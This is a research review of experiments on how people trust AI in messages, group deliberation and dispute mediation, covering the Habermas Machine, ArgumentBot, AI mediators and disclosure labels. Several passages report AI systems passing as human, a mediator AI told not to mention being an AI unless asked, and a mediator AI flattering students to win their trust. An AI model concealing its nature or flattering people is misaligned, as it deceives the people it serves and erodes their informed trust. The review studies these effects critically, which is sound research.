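An older experiment suggests that experience does not necessarily reduce people's distrust of bots. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and told them either the truth or a lie about which it was. Bots that passed as human drew more cooperation than real humans did. They lost this advantage when people knew they were bots, and did not regain it over many rounds of cooperative play. Players in Dvorak and colleagues'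 study could not learn from experience in this way because they got no feedback between games. The bots in the older study did not represent anyone. People might come to trust a bot that represents a person more easily, or they might resent the person who sent it.

### Why recipients seldom suspect AI

Players in the hidden condition knew that an AI might be deciding, but recipients of everyday messages may not think of that possibility. Zhu and Molnar told one group of participants that AI had generated the email, a second that the sender had written it, and a third that they could not know which. They told a fourth group nothing about AI, and these participants judged the sender almost exactly as favorably as those who knew that the sender had written the whole email.

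Zhu and Molnar compare this with a simple model of how people should judge under uncertainty:

*I*<sub>U</sub> = *p*<sub>H</sub> *I*<sub>H</sub> + *p*<sub>AI</sub> *I*<sub>AI</sub>

Here *I*<sub>H</sub> is the impression of someone who certainly wrote the message, *I*<sub>AI</sub> is the impression of someone who certainly used AI, and the two *p* terms are the probabilities of those two cases. Suppose people would rate a human writer 6 and an AI user 4. If they think there is a one-in-four chance that an unknown sender used AI, they should rate that sender 5.5 (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4). The people who heard nothing about AI in effect gave the full 6, as if that chance were zero.

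They had little reason to think so, because 46% of all participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. The share of messages written with AI could be much lower, since some of those participants may have used it for only one difficult email. Even people who read that AI might have been used formed too favorable an impression.

The researchers attribute this to attention. In an earlier study, Molnar and colleagues asked Americans to judge people who went to crowded bars during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants who read nothing about vaccination judged everyone as if vaccinated, but became more critical once a question reminded them that some people were not. People may overlook AI in messages in the same way until something reminds them of it. If so, a single news story about AI mediators could quickly make Ana suspicious.

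Even when people suspect AI involvement, they are poor at detecting it. Dvorak and colleagues showed 647 other people pairs of decisions and paid them for correctly identifying ChatGPT's. In four of the five games they did no better than chance, though they improved when they could also read written reasons, because ChatGPT's were more technical. The model dates from early 2023, and more recent ones may not be recognizable in this way. In *LLM or Human?*, 69 readers with expertise in machine learning could not reliably tell which research abstracts an AI had written or edited. They were still confident in their guesses, and the guesses affected how clear and credible they found the abstracts.

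### Using AI and minding when others do

Many people who penalize AI also use it. Nearly half of Zhu and Molnar's participants had recently written messages with it, yet participants thought badly of an imaginary sender who had done so. Everyone in *LLM or Human?* had used a language model, but they still preferred abstracts they believed a person had written. Dvorak and colleagues' players regularly let ChatGPT make decisions for them, and trusted their partners less for doing the same.

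This looks like a double standard, though none of these studies had the same people judge both their own use of AI and someone else's identical use. The difference could also have an innocent explanation, because people who use AI know why they did it and how much they changed its draft, while recipients have to guess, and many guess that the AI did everything. Players who delegated in the trust game were not being inconsistent either, since a person can reasonably hand a decision to ChatGPT and still doubt that it will return their money.

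Even so, senders who think their own use of AI was harmless may see no reason to disclose it, and then find that the recipient views it very differently.

### When doubt reaches human writers

Suspicion can also fall on people who used no AI. Human hosts wrote every profile in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, so any host who lost trust over suspected AI use lost it by mistake. When participants heard nothing about AI, profiles that sounded like AI scored 71.1 for trust and those that sounded human scored 69.3. The order reversed, to about 70.3 and 71.5, in a group who were told that AI had written some profiles but saw no labels. Average trust hardly changed between the two groups.

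This may explain why hidden AI did no harm in Dvorak and colleagues' games, where players saw no writing that could arouse suspicion. Messages do offer such clues, but they are unreliable. Jakesch and colleagues' participants took personal details and a casual tone as signs of a human, and lists of irrelevant information as signs of an AI. A human mediator who writes careful, even-handed prose might well be mistaken for an AI. Hohenstein and colleagues likewise found that people's guesses about whether their partners used smart replies correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), so some partners probably got poor ratings because they were wrongly suspected of using them.

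In the replication described in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, the more readers believed that an AI had edited a reply labeled as human, the less empathetic they found it. This suggests that a human label does not remove suspicion of AI involvement. The causation could again run the other way, since readers may suspect AI because a reply seems unempathetic.

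For *PEERPEN* (2026), Kim, Gong and colleagues built a writing assistant for people who answer strangers' posts in online mental health communities, and interviewed 15 people who tried it. Participants found that it made replying easier, but they expected that if such tools became common, readers would start to doubt replies that a person had written alone. The researchers call this wider problem "authorship spillover", but did not measure whether it happens. If it does, some of the harm from secret AI use would fall on mediators who never use AI.

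### The missing measurement

Almost none of these experiments asked people again about their trust once they knew the truth about the AI's involvement. Jakesch and colleagues debriefed participants after the ratings. Hohenstein and colleagues explained smart replies to people after the chat and asked them to guess how often their partner had used any, but never told them the answer. Yin and colleagues' participants read the label before they rated the reply. Schilke and Reimann's comparison of disclosure with exposure is an exception.

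The gap matters to anyone tempted to conceal AI, even someone who cares about nothing but keeping trust. Let *g* be the trust that the person would lose by disclosing the AI at the start, *L* the further loss if it comes out later, and *q* the chance that it does. Disclosure costs *g* for certain. Silence costs *g* + *L* with probability *q*, and otherwise nothing. On average, silence therefore protects trust only if:

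*q* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If the concealment penalty (*L*) equals the AI penalty (*g*), staying silent about AI use loses more trust on average than disclosing it once the chance of discovery (*q*) exceeds one half. If *L* is three times *g*, the threshold is one quarter. The experiments on messages and games give many estimates of *g* but almost no information about *L* or *q*.

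## Experiments with AI in group deliberation

AI that helps two people communicate tends to lose some of its advantage once they know it is involved. Results from experiments with groups are more mixed. People who deliberate with an AI's help seem to benefit even when they know about it, but people who only read about such a discussion are less willing to join.

### How the Habermas Machine works

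The Habermas Machine is a set of language models that Google DeepMind built to write statements a divided group can agree on. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They built it on Chinchilla, a language model now several generations old, so newer systems can probably do better.

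The machine works as a caucus mediator, which means that it deals with each person in private and the members of the group never talk to one another. Groups usually had five members. A round took about 15 minutes and went as follows:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts candidate group statements from all the opinions. It drafts 16 at a time, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong.
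3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and the system holds a simulated election with these rankings. It repeats the process until it has four winning statements to show the group.
4. The members rate and rank the four statements, and a real election picks one.
5. Each member writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members rank these too.
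7. Everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The simulated election favors compromise. Suppose Ana, Ben and three colleagues discuss whether their company should adopt a four-day week. Statement A supports it, statement C opposes it, and statement B proposes a six-month trial. The second model predicts these rankings:

- Two people prefer A, then B, then C.
- Two people prefer C, then B, then A.
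- One person prefers B, then A, then C.

Only one person puts B first, yet B beats both A and C by three votes to two. The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, always picks a statement that beats every other one head-to-head, so B, the trial, wins. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit the election step more than any other part of the system for how strongly people endorsed its statements.

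### What the groups made of it

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred, but they were not professionals. The other members saw one statement from their mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

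The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and less like one person's opinion. The panel's ratings of how fairly the statements summed up the group's views did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

The comparison with human mediators did not include critiques. In the other experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They might have done so only because it came later and they had put work into it. To test this, the researchers showed 245 new participants revised statements the machine had written either with or without access to the critiques. They gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

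Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share from the larger camp's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people, the score rose by about eight points on average. It did not rise when people only read and rated one another's opinions. However, opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the increase may be due to private mediation in general rather than to AI.

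The machine's statements reflected dissenters' opinions as well as the majority's. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Based on an analysis of the wording, their opinions had an estimated weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. In surveys that Tessler, Evans and colleagues summarize, participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

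The team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions in 2023. Agreement rose by a similar amount, though opinions on Brexit did not change. Tessler said in a talk covered in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected.

Some support for AI facilitation comes from outside DeepMind. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite Gelauff and colleagues (2023), who found that people rated discussions on Stanford University's online platform as highly with an AI mediator as with a human one. Mediators on that platform mainly make sure everyone gets a chance to speak, so the result provides little evidence about AI-written statements.

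### What the participants knew

Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm generated the group statements, so their main experiments did not involve covert AI. The experiments show that groups can move closer together with the help of an AI they know about.

The article does not say whether people could tell the machine's statement from the human mediator's when they chose between them. The 56% reflects only the statements if they could not, but if they could, it also reflects how they felt about algorithms and about having another participant as their mediator.

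People who know that an algorithm wrote a statement can still misunderstand how it did so. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this problem in a 2025 letter to *Science*. According to the summary in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that seeing the machine as objective may have affected how participants judged it, and that trust in it may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that designers could choose a different rule for combining the rankings to give minorities more weight. Participants who took the statement for a neutral calculation might trust it less after learning that engineers at a technology company had chosen the rule, even though nobody had hidden the AI.

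Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, writes in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who see AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically. He also asks whether they would judge the same statement differently if a human mediator had written it. An experiment could test this by changing only whether the statement is labeled as written by AI or by a human.

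The machine's statement becomes harder to check as the group grows. In a group of five, Ana can check whether it reflects what she wrote. If the machine combined a thousand opinions, nobody could easily tell whether it had made some of them up, and the members would have to trust whoever ran it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose splitting large groups into tables of ten and combining the statements in stages, so that people can inspect each stage.

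### Agreement without contact

Sætra mainly objects that the participants never dealt with one another directly. He thinks deliberation builds trust, empathy and respect through direct disagreement, and points out that the researchers did not measure how participants' attitudes toward each other changed. A group might agree on wording without its members thinking any better of one another.

Others object to the goal of consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the machine's design overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar argument by Volpe that building a system to maximize consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation.

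Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can include a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. Tessler has also conceded that the approach is "minimally deliberative". The 2026 paper leaves open whether people would trust the machine enough for it to withstand a real political dispute.

Newer designs require even less effort from participants. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. Disclosing who wrote the final statement is then not enough, since members may also want to know whether a person or an AI argued for each position.

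### One bot under four names

Everyone in the main Habermas Machine experiments knew about the AI, so those experiments cannot show what difference knowing made. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) varied what people knew about the AI in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*. They built ArgumentBot, which joined ten-minute live chats where groups of four or five people in the UK discussed whether health care should use AI.

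The researchers compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the chat with the list, and the bot posted an argument that nobody had raised, starting with "Have you considered". In one chat, the bot suggested that AI could be more reliable than people.

In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, the bot appeared as "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)". In the second, with 2,611 people, it could also appear as "Alex (AI Participant)" or "Alex (AI Moderator)". Some groups had no bot. The names without "AI" kept the bot's involvement covert, because people could take Alex for a person.

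The table shows the second experiment's results. The last two columns give the difference from groups without a bot, in standard deviations.

| How the bot appeared | Distinct arguments per group | How representative the discussion felt | How equal the chance to contribute felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 | – | – |
| Alex | 16.2 | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.14 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
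| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | −0.19 | −0.16 |

The AI label did not significantly change the number of arguments each person raised. It may still have had some effect, since the moderator increased that number by 0.23 standard deviations without the label and 0.15 with it. An unlabeled moderator drew out significantly more arguments than an unlabeled participant, but a moderator labeled as AI had no significant advantage over a participant labeled as AI. People may defer less to a moderator they know is a machine, but these results are too imprecise to establish that.

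In three of the four versions, the bot significantly lowered ratings of how representative the discussion felt. These ratings were based on whether people thought the discussion reflected their own views, let them speak freely, and included the perspectives of marginalized groups. People also felt that the chance to contribute was less equal, even though the bot did not change how evenly they actually contributed. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments did not always fit the conversation, took attention away from a short discussion, and left out fringe opinions.

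Disclosure cannot be the main cause of the lower ratings, because the moderator lowered them as much without the AI label as with it. The result is less clear for the participant version, where the drop was twice as large with the label. Vuk and colleagues conclude that the label did not change how people saw the discussion, but they report direct comparisons between labeled and unlabeled versions only for the number of arguments.

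None of these questions was about whether people trusted Alex, and the results don't show how people felt when they learned that a supposed fellow participant was software. The topic might make that discovery worse than usual, because an unlabeled bot sometimes argued for using AI.

### Suggested wording and labeled arguments

An AI can also influence a discussion without posting anything. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave people in online political discussions a chat assistant that suggested other ways to phrase their messages. According to Vuk and colleagues' summary of the results, the assistant significantly improved the perceived quality of the conversation and "democratic reciprocity", roughly a willingness to give opponents a fair hearing.

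With this kind of tool, the other person sees only the finished message. In Hohenstein and colleagues' chats, people thought less of partners they suspected of using smart replies. A better conversation is therefore weak evidence of how people would react if they learned that software had suggested their opponent's polite wording.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether labeling an argument as AI-generated makes it less convincing. They studied 1,601 individual Americans, not groups. Each read an argument by OpenAI's GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

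The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The gain was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, not a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 points less support to 0.8 points more, so the label might have a small effect but probably not a large one. Among readers who believed the labels, the gap was 1.8 points, just short of significance. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people found the argument.

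Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. But among readers who saw no label, only 39% thought a person had written the argument, and 31% thought an AI had. Many of them already suspected AI, unlike someone who firmly believes a person wrote the argument and then learns that an AI did.

Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people hold firm views, because opinions on them are easier to change. They think factual arguments may depend less on their author than personal appeals do, and they expect a larger penalty for AI authorship if AI starts to write in a more human style. They revealed the argument's true author to participants only after the last question. If they had then asked the group with the human label to rate its support again, they could have measured whether the arguments kept their influence after participants learned of the deception.

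A label may matter more in a live debate. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), people were more critical of a language model's arguments when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. As with the smart replies, weak arguments might be part of why people suspected AI, so the suspicion may not be what made them critical.

### Reluctance before the discussion starts

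In the German survey that gave the AI penalty its name, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people about discussions they had not yet joined. They described 12 tasks, including selecting participants, summarizing contributions, checking facts and translating. Each of the 1,850 respondents read descriptions of six tasks, three done by AI and three by humans, assigned at random. Respondents rated their interest in taking part from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely") and answered the five questions about deliberative quality, also on 7-point scales.

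AI lowered willingness to take part by 0.30 points and expected quality by 0.29 points, compared with average scores of 3.95 and 4.16 across all descriptions. Because people's answers varied widely, these drops are only about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. Even a small drop could matter to the organizers of a citizens' assembly, who already struggle to recruit people with little interest in politics.

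Respondents were especially hesitant about AI that summarizes, highlights or organizes arguments, or that combines opinions. This is close to what the Habermas Machine does. They rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking.

The penalty was also larger for people who saw AI as riskier. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived AI risk increased the loss of willingness by 0.13 points. For someone average in other respects, the loss would be 0.56 points if they were two points more worried than average and 0.04 if they were two points less worried. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that AI could create a new divide in public life, as people who are wary of it stay away from discussions that use it.

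### Why the results differ

The German survey seems to contradict the experiments with live groups. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that their respondents only imagined the AI, and that actual experience with it might make people view it more favorably. They add that experiments often pay or require people to take part, while real deliberation is voluntary. So someone who would never volunteer for a discussion run by an algorithm may still complete one for money, and may like the result.

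The survey's design may also have made people more aware of the AI. Every respondent read about both AI and human facilitators, while each of ArgumentBot's groups met only one version of Alex. Similarly, in Jakesch and colleagues' Airbnb experiments, people distrusted AI-written profiles only when they saw them alongside human-written ones.

The studies also measured different things. Vuk and colleagues counted arguments, and Gallegos and colleagues measured changes of opinion. Both are measures of influence, whereas the German survey asked people whether they trusted the process. People can find an argument just as persuasive under an AI label and still trust its source less. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the AI label harmed people's feelings about the responder much more than it harmed the reply's perceived accuracy.

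To connect these findings, researchers could invite people to a real discussion, vary whether the invitation mentions AI, and count how many attend. They would then need to measure trust as well as agreement among attendees.

### Whether the benefits depend on secrecy

Once people are in the discussion, hiding the AI's role seems to add little. Groups moved closer together while knowing that an algorithm wrote their statements, and ArgumentBot's AI moderator increased the number of arguments. But in the experiments by Yin and by Kleinert and their colleagues, the AI had a clear advantage over people only when it passed as human. The reason may be that sympathy loses much of its value if nobody feels it, while a good compromise or an overlooked argument is useful whoever thought of it.

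Hiding the AI's role might still help with recruitment, because some people would join a discussion led by a human but not one led by an AI. These tend to be the people who worry most about AI, so secrecy would attract the participants most likely to object if they found out. An organizer who cares only about how well the discussion goes has little reason to take that risk.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues write that parties to a negotiation would have to agree beforehand to the use of AI. They also suggest that a human facilitator could draft statements with the machine, then edit them before sharing them with the group. The participants would then know about the AI only if the facilitator told them. They note that trust and empathy may matter more in conflict resolution than in political deliberation, so people who accept an AI-written policy statement might still object to an AI in a personal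 quarrel like Ana and Ben's.

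## Experiments with AI mediators in disputes

In a dispute, each side usually thinks the other has done something wrong, so a mediator has to deal with anger as well as disagreement. Several experiments have used an AI as the mediator, and it has mostly done about as well as the human mediators in the same study, or better. The experiments provide much less evidence about trust, because researchers rarely asked participants what they thought of the mediator once they knew it was an AI.

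### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

James Hale and Jonathan Gratch ran the most detailed of these experiments, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They recruited 164 Americans online to play a seller in a dispute with a customer. The customer bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived, and wants a refund. The seller thinks the customer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. The two can bargain over the refund, the reviews, and whether either apologizes.

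Sellers had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were also recruited online and were not professionals, so the experiment compares AI with beginners. The buyer was always an AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer because many human buyers never get angry, and such disputes tend to collapse when a seller answers an angry buyer with anger. After eight messages in total, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

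The AI mediator used two language models. After every message, the smaller one (GPT-5 mini) read the conversation and rated the need to step in from one to ten. Its instructions listed reasons to step in, such as personal attacks, deadlock, a misunderstanding, an impossible demand, or a request for help. If the rating was above seven, the larger model (GPT-5) wrote a message to both sides. Human mediators read the same list and also decided after every message whether to step in. On average, the AI stepped in 7.1 times per dispute and the humans 6.2 times.

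The threshold of seven came from a test on recorded disputes, where it led the AI to step in more often when talks were heading for failure. *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, which used disputes from the same collection, similarly found that GPT intervened more when people were frustrated. Its participants also thought GPT's messages were more likely to lead to a resolution than those of novice humans.

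### How a trade helps both sides

Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues to show how much each one mattered. The AI buyer's points were fixed. Both kinds of mediator could see the points.

| Issue | What the buyer wants | Buyer's points | What the seller wants | Average seller's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | A full refund | 57 | No refund | 39 |
| Buyer's review | To keep it up | 14 | To have it removed | 30 |
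| Seller's review | To have it removed | 16 | To keep it up | 16 |
| Apology | To receive one | 13 | To receive one | 15 |

Each side's score is the sum, over the four issues, of the points placed on an issue (*w*) multiplied by how well that side did on it (*l*, from 0 to 1):

*U* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*l*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*l*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*l*<sub>3</sub> + *w*<sub>4</sub>*l*<sub>4</sub>

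A partial refund counted as 0.5 for both sides, and both scored zero if either walked away. Players could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good deal, so they had some reason to bargain seriously.

Suppose the two sides settle on a partial refund, leave both reviews up and do not apologize. The buyer scores 42.5 (half of 57, plus 14) and the seller scores 35.5 (half of 39, plus 16). If the seller instead gives a full refund and the buyer removes the bad review in return, the buyer scores 57 and the seller scores 46 (30 plus 16). Both are better off, and their joint score rises from 78 to 103.

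The room for such trades depends on how differently the two sides rank the issues. Hale and Gratch treated each side's points as a vector and measured this room as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The result is zero when both sides weight the issues identically. It is only 0.08 for the average seller in the table, who, like the buyer, cares most about the refund. It would be 0.59 for a seller who put 70 points on removing the buyer's review and ten on each other issue. For that seller, the trade is worth 80 points and the partial refund only 15.

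### What the AI mediator changed

The AI suggested trades at 38% of the points where it could have stepped in, compared with 7% for human mediators. It also made specific offers, such as that the buyer could return the item for a full refund but pay for shipping, while one human mediator only told both sides that they would have to compromise.

Sellers also expressed less negative emotion after the AI stepped in. The average score GPT-4.1 gave their messages for negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI's messages to 0.18 just after. The change was not significant with a human mediator, or at the moments when an AI would have stepped in if there had been one. This runs against a common doubt among practitioners. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*, for example, calls generative AI ill-equipped to help people with the strong emotions of a mediation. But GPT-4.1's ratings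 agreed only moderately with those of human readers for anger (a correlation of 0.58) and hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03), and the negative score combined all three.

Better trades and calmer messages did not clearly lead to better outcomes. When there was more room for trades, joint scores were higher with the AI than with human mediators, but the effect was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.056). A similar effect on sellers' scores was significant (*p* = 0.04).

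| Mediator | Disputes | Walked away | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

The failure rates did not differ significantly either. With so few disputes, the gap between AI and human mediators had to reach about 19 percentage points to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. It also could not show whether the AI would compare as well with trained mediators or when both disputants were human.

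When an AI mediator proposes terms, this may affect trust. Hale and Gratch note that proposing terms resembles evaluative mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions instead of only helping people talk. The 12 students in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* tried an AI mediator in a scripted team disagreement. They liked its neutrality and felt that it made conceding easier, but they questioned its neutrality more as it guided the team more actively. Ana has little reason to doubt the settlement if she learns that an AI only softened the wording of Ben's messages, but if it proposed the split of credit, she may want to know how it arrived at that.

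### What the sellers knew

Hale and Gratch do not report what they told sellers about the mediator beforehand. Sellers assigned an AI mediator waited in an online lobby about five minutes on average, although the AI was available immediately. The delay presumably kept them from guessing that no person was joining.

After the dispute, sellers answered questions about their impressions of the system. They learned what they had been dealing with only afterwards, in a debriefing. Those with an AI mediator read that "all other parties were AI-powered agents". Hale and Gratch report no measure of trust after the debriefing.

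With one more page of questions after the debriefing, the researchers could have compared trust in the mediator between sellers with an AI mediator and sellers with a human one. Sellers in every group learned that the buyer was an AI, which might have annoyed them whoever mediated, so a difference in trust between these two groups would have reflected the mediator's identity and performance. Ratings from before the debriefing would have helped to separate those two effects. The evidence would still have been limited, because the sellers had at most a $3 bonus at stake in the settlement and no real customer to face again.

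### Preparing for a roommate conflict

Mediators often meet each side alone before bringing them together. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus tested whether an AI could handle this stage. They asked 38 students to imagine a conflict with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students prepared with an AI and 18 with a professional human mediator, each for eight to ten minutes.

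The AI consisted of several GPT-4o modules. One estimated the student's priorities and mood, another wrote the next question, and a third approved the question or sent it back. At the end, another module wrote a report for a human mediator. The AI inferred students' preferences with about a third less error than the human mediators did.

Students rated their trust in the mediator on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. Trust rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a human. Both increases were significant and nearly the same size. The students never went on to negotiate, so the ratings reflect how the conversation felt to them, not whether it helped.

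Some of that trust may have come from flattery. The AI's messages contained praise or agreement about twice as often as the human mediators' messages (36.6% against 18.9%). Students who talked to the AI became slightly more attached to their positions, while those who talked to a person became more flexible. Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to agree less and challenge vague answers. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, and trust rose only from 3.00 to 3.41, an increase that was not statistically significant. The group was small and the researchers did not compare the two versions directly, but a mediator who challenges people may well earn less of their trust while preparing them better.

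Bergen and Kraus do not state what they told the students, so it is unclear whether the students knew they were talking to an AI. The AI's instructions were to introduce itself "naturally as their mediator", not to mention being an AI, and to admit it if a student asked directly. These instructions prevent an outright lie but protect only people who think to ask. Many may not, since Zhu and Molnar's email readers judged senders as if AI did not exist unless something reminded them of it. If the students did not know, their ratings measure trust in an undetected AI.

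In *Using AI in My Disputes?*, Choi interviewed 12 potential clients of mediators and surveyed 152. They accepted a mediator's use of AI more readily for preparation than during the session. Their acceptance also depended on whether they trusted the mediator to use AI responsibly, and learning afterwards that the mediator had used AI could damage that trust.

### A machine that most people took for a person

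An older experiment came closer to covert mediation in a serious conflict. *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that paired 48 Jewish and 48 Arab students at the University of Haifa. The partners sat in separate rooms and together made a comic strip about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, each choosing from 157 ready-made phrases in their own language.

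Experts had scored each phrase by how much it would inflame or calm either side, and the automated mediator used these scores to track the tension in the story. If the story stayed bland, the mediator asked the pair to give their own points of view. Once the story became heated, it asked for ideas about a resolution. It could also prompt a student who was contributing too little. Half of the pairs had this mediator, and the other half had human mediators with years of experience in such meetings.

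The researchers did not tell students whether their mediator was a person or a machine. Of the 48 students with the automated mediator, 36 thought it was a person. Both kinds of mediation reduced anger toward the other group by similar amounts, and students rated them as equally fair. But students trusted the human mediators significantly more, rating their trust at an average of 5.15 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.44 for the automated mediator.

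Participants saw no AI label, so a label cannot explain this gap. The researchers suggest that the human mediators' messages seemed more natural. Today's language models write far more fluently than this rule-based system and might close the gap. But the result shows that people can trust an AI mediator less than a human one even before they know it is an AI, and a study of what happens when they find out would have to account for that.

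Zancanaro and colleagues also found that students' attitudes and satisfaction did not depend on whether they thought the mediator was a computer. But guessing this on a questionnaire is different from being told, and the researchers do not report telling students the truth and then asking about trust again.

### Labels on mediators

Researchers have seldom run label experiments on mediators. *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025) comes closest. In this online experiment on court-attached mediation, 1,000 participants had either a chatbot or a human as mediator and received a settlement proposal drafted by either AI or a person. Participants were skeptical of AI mediation at first, but much less so after going through the process and reading the proposal. They often judged the AI's proposals fairer and more accurate than the human ones. Neither the chatbot mediator nor the AI-drafted proposal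 significantly changed their satisfaction or their willingness to accept the proposal.

This supports the idea that experience reduces the AI penalty, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suspected for deliberation. But if the AI's proposals were also better written, the effect of the label can't be separated from the effect of the writing. If people began as skeptics, they also knew about the AI early and had time to get used to it. Someone who learns of the AI after signing becomes skeptical only once the process is over, and may reinterpret what had seemed fair.

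Acceptance also depended on how the system was explained. A general explanation increased acceptance when a chatbot mediated, but a case-specific explanation backfired when a person had written the proposal. The effect of disclosure may therefore depend on what people are told beyond the fact that AI was involved.

Other comparisons do not involve the parties to the dispute. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* (Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, 2025) describes a study by Tan and colleagues in which evaluators compared a language model with human mediators. The evaluators rated the model's choice of intervention as equal to or better than the humans' in 62% of cases, and its messages as equal or better in 84%. They were not expert mediators and had no stake in the disputes.

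Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy also report experiments by Schneiders and colleagues on legal advice. People were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source, but they relied more on the lawyer when they knew it. In the experiments on emotional support, too, people preferred humans only when the source was labeled. No participant in the legal advice experiments had to decide whether to stand by a choice made before learning the source.

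### Testing whether agreements survive

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people keep an agreement after they learn that an AI mediated it. To test this, researchers would need to study real disputes, randomize when people learn about the AI, and record what they do afterwards.

Two projects suggest that it is practical to run experiments with AI in disputes. Chandra, Chen and Nagarathinam (2025), in *The Impact of Online Dispute Resolution on the Judicial Outcomes in India*, randomly offered people with traffic fines help from a chatbot, a recorded phone line, a human agent or a combination. In 11,694 records, the chatbot alone did not significantly increase the time people took. But they measured only time, clicks and pages viewed, which reveal little about trust. Huang, Liu and Tang (2024), in *Using AI in Small-loan Mediation*, registered a plan for an experiment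 on 5,000 loan disputes in China. In a random half, the mediator would see an AI's prediction of whether the case would settle. They planned to record how much debt was then collected, which is close to a measure of compliance. Neither project varied when people learned about the AI.

Disputes over small debts would suit the missing study, because researchers can check whether the debtor pays. A human mediator would send messages drafted by an AI, and each settlement would require payment within 60 days. Researchers could randomly assign the disputes to four groups.

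| When the parties learn about the AI | Who tells them |
|---|---|
| Before mediation starts | The mediator |
| A week after signing | The mediator |
| A week after signing | An outside auditor |
| After the payment deadline | The mediator |

The clearest test of compliance would compare people told about the AI by the mediator a week after signing with people told after the payment deadline. The two groups have the same experience until they sign, so if fewer people pay in the group that learns early, the news is the likely cause. Comparing payments with the group that knew from the start would be less reliable, because disclosure could change who signs. That group is still needed to measure how much concealment reduces trust. The group told by the auditor would show whether exposure does more harm than a voluntary admission.

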